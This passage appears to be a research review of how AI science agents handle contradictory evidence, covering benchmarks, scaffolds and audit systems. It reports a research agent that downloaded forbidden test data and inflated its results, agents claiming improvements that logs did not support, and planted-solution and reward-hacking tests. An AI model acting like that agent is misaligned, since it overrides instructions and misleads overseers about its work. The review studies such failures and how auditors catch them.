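The result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. The first step in identifying a molecule may be to request a spectrum, which the agent would have done anyway, while a nearly complete successful run often leaves the agent little to do. The researchers also measured success rates here, but in their abstract they claim that the poor reasoning patterns persist when agents receive such help. Supporting that claim would require labelling the new traces as well.

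The failed runs give more direct evidence about whether agents revise their beliefs. Agents that received nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time when identifying molecules or ions, compared with at least 40% when predicting material properties. An agent given a mistaken line of reasoning seems to follow it to the end. In the ion task, however, the sample is limited and repeating the failed run's tests uses some of it up, so an agent that recognised the mistake might not have enough left to correct it.

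### How much depends on the model?

According to the abstract, the model determines both performance and behaviour, accounting for 41.4% of the explained variance, while the scaffold accounts for 1.5%. Both figures come from an analysis of task success and don't measure how often agents revised their beliefs.

The researchers first gave each model questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate ability from right and wrong answers while allowing for the difficulty of each question. A second statistical model used these abilities, along with the task and the scaffold, to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

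Such shares depend on what a study compares. The three models differed widely in ability, while the two scaffolds were minimal and did nearly the same thing. Comparing three similar models in two very different scaffolds could have made the scaffold's share much larger. The researchers acknowledge leaving out more elaborate scaffolds, such as those that plan ahead or have several agents debate. Their finding that the scaffold hardly mattered therefore doesn't extend to a scaffold like EpiCompass.

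The graphs all come from ReAct, so they can't show whether the scaffold affected revision. Experts separately hand-labelled 773 traces covering both scaffolds, and most of the behaviours they marked varied more between models than between scaffolds.

### Results from 2026 models

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS all have stronger successors. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the work with newer models in *Open-Endedness Bench*, where they scored the logs of 119 existing runs. They also turned each log into a graph, but they counted only the occasions that called for a response and measured how often the agent responded well, so they didn't penalise an agent that had nothing to revise.

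Their revision score is the share of contradicted research ideas that the agent later repaired or whose failure it explained. It doesn't count contradictions that the agent traced to a broken run. Simply dropping an idea because "that did not work" earns no credit, and a run needs at least five contradicted ideas to get a score. These are the results for tasks in which agents tried to improve a language model by training it further:

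| Model | Average revision score | Runs with a score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.67 | 6 of 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.62 | 8 of 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.60 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 5 of 12 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.43 | 12 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | none | 0 of 12 |

By this measure, the models dealt properly with roughly half of the ideas that their own results contradicted. The 26% from the earlier study counted traces instead of contradicted ideas, so the higher figure here does not show an improvement. The result is close to the rough estimate of 47% to 64% for the older models, but the tasks and definitions differ too much to show that nothing has changed.

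The scores are also too uncertain to rank the models. Claude Fable 5's score comes from a single run, and the labelling model, GLM-5.3, is a later version of the model that scored highest. These methods depend heavily on written reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.08 on a separate measure of whether experiments answer questions the agent has written down, but Shi and colleagues explain that a model scores low on this measure when its log omits its reasoning. The score may therefore be a very poor measure of how Claude Opus 5 handled its experiments.

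In one of the project's runs, the agent launched 62 experiments, but only 30 had results that it read, judged and did not later withdraw. Shi and colleagues checked claimed improvements against the logged results and found that only 16–29% were real.

Some habits may become visible only over a much longer period. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ran hundreds of experiments over several weeks. It tended to stay close to earlier choices, pursue whatever had just worked, and avoid risks after a bold idea failed. This is one case study, but an agent with these habits would rarely put itself in a position where it had to revise a belief. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports an agent that spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief, though it may have changed its mind without writing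 it down.

### Solutions left in plain view

Testers can more easily measure whether an agent uses what it finds if they know exactly what there is to find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Cohere, which develops language models, tested one of the company's models and two others by leaving complete solutions where the agents would come across them. They describe the agents as lacking environmental curiosity, the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

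The researchers modified three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, which covers varied command-line work; SWE-Bench Verified, in which agents fix faults in real software; and AppWorld, which involves everyday tasks in simulated apps. In the first two, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command whose description includes the words "returns the complete solution to this task". If the agent assumes that it has to solve the task from scratch, finding either of these is very unlikely, though neither is an anomaly in a dataset.

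The table shows the percentage of runs in which the solution appeared in the output the agent received, followed by the percentage in which the agent opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in a command.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81 seen, 37 used | 79 seen, 50 used | 80 seen, 50 used |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98 seen, 17 used | 53 seen, 6 used | 94 seen, 15 used |
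| AppWorld | 98 seen, 0.5 used | 100 seen, 0.3 used | 91 seen, 6 used |

The Command A figures are for a version of Cohere's model that the researchers had trained further on command-line tasks. All three models could have solved many more tasks by using the planted solutions. GPT-OSS solved only 40–46% of the original tasks on its first attempt, and the planted solutions raised its success rate by 11 percentage points on Terminal-Bench but by less than 3 points on the other two benchmarks.

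The agents could use a solution if something drew their attention to it. When GPT-OSS came across the file on Terminal-Bench, a request to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised its use of the file from 37% to 53%. When instructed to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs and solved 82% of the tasks.

Giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files made them less likely to use the solution on SWE-Bench Verified. The rate for GPT-OSS fell from 17% to 11% in one scaffold and from 16% to 8% in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editing tool starts editing without looking around first. Their statement that removing the tool roughly doubles the use of solutions is true only for the second scaffold.

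The same tool raised success rates on the original benchmark, which doesn't fit the abstract's claim that the settings that maximise curiosity also perform best. The claim holds for the prompts tested on Terminal-Bench, where an instruction to investigate every file gave both the highest use of solutions and the highest success rate on the unmodified tasks.

GPT-OSS can be set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. On Terminal-Bench, it used the solution in 11% of runs at low effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. This was partly because it found the file more often, but among runs that found it, the share that used it also rose, from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, extra reasoning made almost no difference.

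The researchers trained one copy of Cohere's model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy solved more tasks on the first attempt (44% vs. 35%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% vs. 6.3%). With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained copy solved slightly more.

Engländer and colleagues think the model learns to look for what it expects because the tool outputs in its training examples usually fit the plan. But specialised training doesn't always have this effect. On SWE-Bench Verified, a copy of the model trained on software repair used the solution 21% of the time, compared with 15% for a copy trained on general command-line work.

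### Were the agents refusing to cheat?

An agent that finds a file called solution.sh might reasonably leave it alone. The user asked it to solve a problem, and copying an answer that someone seems to have left there by mistake could count as cheating. If that is why the agents didn't use the solutions, the experiment measured their restraint rather than their ability to notice.

Engländer and colleagues also considered whether agents suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read the reasoning in runs where GPT-OSS or GLM-4.7 had seen the solution but not used it, and sort these runs into five categories. GLM-4.7 found no run in which the agent rejected the solution as suspicious. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in 0.2–4.9% of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark. In most of the others, the agent never mentioned the solution. On SWE-Bench Verified, this was true of more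 than 96% of such runs for both models.

None of the five categories covered agents that thought using the solution would be unfair or against the rules. Such runs would probably have been counted under "prefers own approach", so few agents openly objected to using the solution. But this analysis also relies on written reasoning, and a model trained not to exploit its tests might skip a solution without mentioning it.

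The researchers also argue that deliberate avoidance wouldn't decrease as agents reason more. That is plausible but not certain, since extra reasoning could make an agent better at justifying a shortcut. The 95% rate under direct instructions doesn't settle the question either, because telling an agent to run the file both points out the file and permits the agent to use it.

A smaller experiment provides better evidence. The researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, the usual name for a project's introductory notes, which nobody would think it was cheating to open. If the agents had avoided solution.sh because opening it seemed like cheating, they should have opened README.md much more often. GPT-OSS opened it in 37.5% of runs on Terminal-Bench, almost exactly the same rate as for solution.sh.

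This makes reluctance to cheat an unlikely explanation for most of the gap on that benchmark, at least for that model. It also suggests that an agent that sees README.md in a list of files and doesn't open it has neglected to look around rather than ignored a solution, because it doesn't know that the file contains one. That can't explain the AppWorld result, since the command's description stated what it would return. Reluctance to cheat also remains most plausible for AppWorld, and the researchers did not test an innocent-looking version of that command.

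Engländer and colleagues give an agent credit for curiosity when it copies a planted answer, but a test of reward hacking might well penalise the same behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a good result by manipulating the evaluation, for example by training on the test questions, and Shi and colleagues lower an agent's score for it. A tester could avoid this conflict by planting something that any honest worker would use, such as a note that one of the instruments is faulty, or by giving credit to an agent that tells the user about the planted answer and asks permission to use it.

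## What makes models better at noticing and revising?

Extra instructions had uneven effects in the tests described so far. Telling models to "think in opposites" helped them find number rules, but a memo describing the visible pattern did little to help with altered famous datasets. Researchers have also built methods specifically for this problem, which make an agent write down its beliefs, have it try to refute its own claims, or give the checking to someone else.

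### Attaching a probability to every hypothesis

An agent's beliefs are usually scattered through its messages, so it is hard to see whether a result changed any of them. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Izumi Takahara and Teruyasu Mizoguchi of the University of Tokyo propose the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), a scaffold in which the agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence.

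They tested it on questions about crystals. One task concerned double perovskites, in which two different metals share one type of site. The agent had to work out which arrangement of the metals a particular simulation program prefers for each compound, and why. One cycle went like this:

1. The agent proposed that compatibility between the metals' electronic structures decides the arrangement. It gave this a probability of 0.50, with written reasons and an observation that would test it.
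2. It ran calculations with the simulation program.
3. It attached the results as evidence, certified that they were trustworthy, and stated a new probability. This eventually fell to 0.14.
4. HEP lets an agent mark a hypothesis as refuted only at 0.2 or below, and as supported only at 0.8 or above. At 0.14, the agent could record a refutation.
5. It proposed a refined version, based on how the two metals share electrons, at 0.58. New evidence lowered that to 0.18, and the agent began to look at the atoms on a different site, which appear as an exception in its final rule.

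HEP doesn't calculate new probabilities with Bayes' rule, so the agent chooses each one itself. A fall from 0.50 to 0.14 corresponds to 2.6 bits of evidence, but the protocol doesn't check whether the calculations provided that much.

The agent also decides whether its own calculations are trustworthy. If it doesn't certify a result, HEP keeps the result in the record but leaves the probability unchanged. An agent could therefore dismiss unwelcome results as faulty calculations. A reader could at least detect this by checking whether the agent rejected contradictions more often than confirmations. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest giving this decision to a program or an independent auditor.

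### Revision or mostly confirmation?

In each of three tasks, the agent proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses and settled all of them. "Supported" was the most common outcome in every task. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the agent built its later hypotheses from earlier ones that had survived testing. Its confidence started at 0.35 on average for new ideas and 0.81 for hypotheses that merged several earlier ones. In every task, evidence also moved its confidence in some hypotheses across 0.5, in both directions.

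But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say that either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it didn't test those hypotheses severely enough. The thresholds make the second possibility hard to rule out. A hypothesis that starts at 0.7 needs less than one bit of favourable evidence to count as supported, but more than three bits of contrary evidence to count as refuted. The average merged hypothesis started above the threshold for support.

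If ten independent hypotheses each had an 80% chance of being true, all ten would be true only about 11% of the time. The agent's confident hypotheses were related, so this calculation doesn't apply exactly, but an unbroken run of successes should still make a reader suspicious. The records show that the agent revised tentative ideas, but not that it could give up an idea it was already confident about.

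Takahara and Mizoguchi also compared HEP with an ordinary planning agent that used the same model, GPT-5.5, in three runs each. The planning agent never explicitly updated a belief, while the agent with HEP did so regularly. This difference is partly built into the method, because only the agent with HEP had a tool for updating beliefs, and each successful use of it counted as an update.

The comparison covered what the agents did, not which agent's conclusions were more accurate. The HEP agent's final rules did predict the preferred structures of compounds it hadn't examined when it formed the rules, but the planning agent might have found equally good rules.

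### Making rival explanations predict first

In HEP, a hypothesis is a sentence with a probability, so a failed prediction doesn't necessarily show which part of the hypothesis is wrong. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent expresses each hypothesis as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, arrows showing which variables affect which, and equations for those effects. The model can also include unmeasured factors. The agent keeps several such models at once.

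Suppose an agent is studying an unfamiliar force, which measures 16 units at distance 1. (The numbers are invented, but the steps are EvoSCM's.)

1. **Choose an experiment.** One model says that the force falls with the square of the distance, and another says that it falls in simple proportion to distance. The agent looks for an experiment on which they disagree strongly, and picks distance 4.
2. **Predict.** Before measuring, the agent records that the first model predicts 1 unit and the second predicts 4.
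3. **Compare.** The measurement is 2, so both models are wrong. The agent writes a correction rule, such as "the force falls faster than distance but more slowly than distance squared".
4. **Revise.** EvoSCM allows changes to a number, an equation, an arrow or a hidden factor, and prefers the shallower changes where they are enough. Changing the exponent to 1.5 fits both measurements. So does keeping the inverse-square law and adding a constant background force of about 1.07.
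5. **Check the past.** The agent tests each revised model against all the earlier measurements and discards any that no longer fit. Both survive.
6. **Repeat.** At distance 16, the two survivors predict about 0.25 and 1.1, so that is a good place to measure next.

The fourth step is the problem Duhem described. EvoSCM can keep both possibilities until an experiment separates them. The agent writes its predictions down first, so it can't quietly reinterpret a contradiction as what it had predicted.

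Zhao and colleagues tested EvoSCM on DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of simulated worlds with unusual forces. The basic agent used the same models without EvoSCM.

| Model and scaffold | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within five attempts | Experiments used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, basic agent | 1.9% | 9.1% | 1,045 |
| GPT-5.4, EvoSCM | 38.1% | 54.5% | 736 |
| GPT-5.5, basic agent | 7.3% | 27.3% | 2,206 |
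| GPT-5.5, EvoSCM | 56.4% | 63.6% | 1,685 |

The five-attempt figures are all multiples of 1/11, so the test probably used 11 worlds. If so, GPT-5.5 solved seven with EvoSCM and three without it. That is a small set of problems, but with EvoSCM both models also used fewer experiments and made prediction errors at least 100 times smaller.

These scores measure whether the agent found the law, not how it responded to contradictions. EvoSCM also changes how the agent chooses experiments and gives it equations to calculate with, and either could explain much of the gain. PiEvo, a rival method in the comparison, also revises its scientific principles as evidence comes in, but it keeps them in ordinary language. With GPT-5.5, it solved 9.1% on the first attempt, hardly more than the basic agent. Writing beliefs down and revising them may therefore help little unless the agent can calculate precise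 predictions from them.

### Trying to break a hypothesis

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that publishing code and results, now routine, doesn't show whether an experiment could have refuted the hypothesis. If an agent changes its method, its dataset and a setting at once and its score improves, the experiment can't show that the method caused the improvement.

*AIGS* (2024) describes an early system that gives this job to a separate falsification agent. The agent searches the research record for the largest changes in performance from one round to the next. It then repeats the experiment several times with and without the factor that supposedly caused the change. If the improvement remains without that factor, this is evidence against the explanation.

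Running many tests makes an agent more likely to accept a false hypothesis by chance. Suppose an agent tests a false hypothesis ten times, each test has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring the hypothesis, and the agent announces the first success. It will then announce a false result in about 40% of such investigations. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, in which agents run a sequence of falsification tests under a limit on false positives (accepting false hypotheses).

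The earlier illustration with invented numbers shows how such a limit can work. There, a test of a false hypothesis confirmed it with probability 0.4 and contradicted it with probability 0.6. Start a running score at 1, multiply it by 1.5 after each confirmation, and divide it by 1.5 after each contradiction. If the hypothesis is false, the average factor per test is:

0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (1/1.5) = 1

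On average, then, the score of a false hypothesis doesn't grow. Ville's inequality implies that such a score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the agent runs and whenever it decides to stop. An agent that accepts a hypothesis only when its score reaches 20 therefore accepts a false one at most 5% of the time. In this illustration, the rate is about 4%.

The guarantee assumes that the agent counts every test. If the agent misses half of the contradictions, the score will eventually reach 20 in almost every investigation. Sequential testing protects against stopping at a lucky moment, but not against missed contradictions or a badly designed test.

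In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose a "falsification-first standard" for judging claims, under which agents would actively look for ways a claim can fail. They are concerned with claims that agents produce by analysing data without new experiments, because an agent can easily try one analysis after another until something looks publishable. The evidence against the claim is then missing because nobody ran or published the analyses that would have exposed it.

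It is hard to decide which attempts to disprove a claim are good enough. Suppose that true claims always survive. If an experiment would expose a false claim 90% of the time, surviving it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by ten. If it would expose a false claim only 10% of the time, surviving it multiplies the odds by about 1.1, and surviving five such experiments multiplies them by only about 1.7. An agent rewarded for getting its claims accepted could technically meet the standard with many weak experiments, so it would be safer for someone else to choose the experiments.

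### Auditors with access to the record

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step of its work, including code, data and intermediate reports. Separate audit agents can search this record, trace a claim back to the analysis behind it, and rerun it.

To measure how well this works, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An audit agent running GPT-5.6-Sol then had to identify the altered claims and cite evidence from the record.

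They scored it with F1, which combines the share of altered claims the auditor found with the share of its accusations that were right. A perfect auditor scores 1, and one that called all 50 claims false would score 0.67 because only half of its accusations would be right. The audit agent scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the final report, so without the record it must have missed most of the errors.

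A record alone wasn't enough. Auditors did worse with the records of two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent. One Kosmos report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% when the true value was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary that should have held the true value just pointed to another file. Queen and colleagues had removed from the coding agent's report a warning that the agent chose and evaluated its model on the same data. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was spread over separate experiments.

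They also asked eight people to find planted errors in a paper within an hour. Four had the paper and its code, while the other four also had the full record and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With the record and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

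The abstract's claim that people found 14 times as many errors comes from the second row. Only one person in the first group found a planted error, so the ratio could easily have been very different with other participants. The study also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the audit agent rather than the record. The audit agents also raised false alarms. One withdrew an accusation after a participant pointed to evidence in a figure.

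An audit agent also found a serious fault that nobody had planted. During an earlier project on protein mutations, the research agent had downloaded the test data despite an instruction not to. The audit agent traced the research agent's results to that download and identified the round in which it happened. Queen and colleagues then restored the system to an earlier state and blocked the download.

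The planted errors all contradicted something in the record, so the tests show that auditors can catch an agent that obtained a reading of 11.0 and reported 10.0. They are much weaker evidence that auditors can catch an anomaly the agent never calculated, because finding it would require a new analysis. Audit agents can run new analyses, but the tests didn't measure how often they would.

### What 936 agents corrected, and what they missed

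Agents can also check one another without a designated auditor. *A Society of AI Scientists* (Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors, preprint, November 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms for 12 weeks. The agents produced 936 studies, choosing their own hypotheses and running computational experiments within broad topics and budgets set by people.

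*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that in the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected themselves before publication, 32 times in all. Times Higher Education quotes one agent that announced an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" because a mistake of that kind "should not sit unshared".

These corrections are good evidence that agents can notice a mistake, report it and change a stated conclusion. Although 20 of the 62 agents made corrections, the success rate is unknown because the other 42 may have had nothing to correct or may have missed their mistakes. Showing that the shared forum encouraged the corrections would also require a comparison with agents working alone.

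The preprint concludes that "interaction among agents was not sufficient by itself to ensure scientific rigour", Times Higher Education reports. Agents often overlooked errors in the code when they judged work from the manuscript alone. One laboratory founded a journal whose AI reviewers also ran the code and examined the data, and they caught flaws that text-only reviewers had missed.

Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news article that relies on the science site Hayadan, reports that rerunning the code to check important review comments changed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The article doesn't make clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers', so the figure shows that rerunning the code mattered but not who had been wrong.

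*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that two AI judges rated the agents' papers higher for rigour than human preprints, with averages of 9.02 and 7.00 out of 10. AI reviewers in the same experiment had missed errors when they read only the text, so a paper that sounded careful could have scored higher than its code deserved.

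Reviewers are also less useful when they share the author's assumptions. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team used separate coordinating, working and reviewing agents in a protein design competition. The reviewer helped but didn't guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

People can bring assumptions that differ from an AI agent's. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three X-ray experiments on nanoparticles in which people and agents worked together and kept full transcripts. In these experiments, 59–68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, though a single participant might eventually have caught some of the same errors.

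A valid criticism helps only if it changes what the agent does. In *How a Prediction Dies* (2026), an agent on a public platform registered a claim about how links between problem areas would develop. Three challenges from other agents then forced it through four versions of its test criterion in three days.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two agents had six days each to investigate the questions behind unpublished AI papers. They used AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that human experts later raised. The agents added caveats to their findings but continued in the same direction, and the original authors rejected both agents' papers. A better reviewer would not have been enough, because the AI reviewers had already told the agents about these problems.

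Each of these is a small set of cases. The successful one involved a criterion that could be rewritten in a few lines, a much smaller revision than giving up several days of work.

### Better scaffolds or better training?

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that scaffolds barely matter and that developers must train reasoning directly. In EvoSCM, the same model solved many more problems in a different scaffold, which seems to contradict the claim about scaffolds, but the two studies compared different things.

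The 1.5% figure for the scaffold comes from two minimal scaffolds, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared two successive OpenAI models in very different scaffolds. In their results table, the choice of scaffold accounts for 91% of the variation among the four first-attempt scores, and the choice of model for 7%. These percentages are only loosely comparable with the 1.5%, which was calculated differently.

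Zhao and colleagues also tested four other methods, including one that improves the agent's prompts and another that saves lessons from past attempts. With GPT-5.5, these four and the basic agent all scored between 7% and 11% on the first attempt. Comparing only those five would suggest that the scaffold hardly matters. Most plausibly, many scaffold changes help little, while a few help a lot on suitable problems.

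How much a scaffold helps depends on the model. When Takahara and Mizoguchi gave HEP to weaker models, GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% of its hypotheses unsettled. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses. EvoSCM raised GPT-5.5's first-attempt score by 49 percentage points, but GPT-5.4's by only 36. Takahara and Mizoguchi conclude that scaffolds and capable models complement each other, which fits these results better than crediting either one alone.

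None of these comparisons directly measures how often an agent revises a belief after meeting a contradiction. The EvoSCM scores and the 1.5% figure measure task success, and the HEP comparison counts types of steps. Yu and colleagues came closer by measuring the share of runs in which an agent recognised a conflict but kept its hypothesis, which EpiCompass reduced. A fuller test would run the same model with and without a scaffold on data with planted contradictions. It would also include misleading chance results, to check that the scaffold doesn't simply make the agent revise its beliefs more often.

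Some evidence suggests that training helps too. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to propose more varied tests, and the models then found more hidden rules without special instructions. However, the models were practicing how to look for contradictions, which is different from practicing how to give up a belief. Newer models' gains on bluffbench must come largely from changes in the models, since the scaffold was minimal, but the scores don't show which part of their training was responsible.

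It isn't clear what such training should reward. If developers reward correct final answers, a model that names PECAM1 from memory gets the same reward as one that analyses the file. A model rewarded for changing its mind could learn to drop sound conclusions after any odd reading.

Training on paired data like Zhang and Li's would avoid both problems, because it would reward the model for changing its answer only when the evidence had changed. The training set would also need examples in which the model should doubt the data. Otherwise, the model would learn to accept a file in which someone has swapped two genes.
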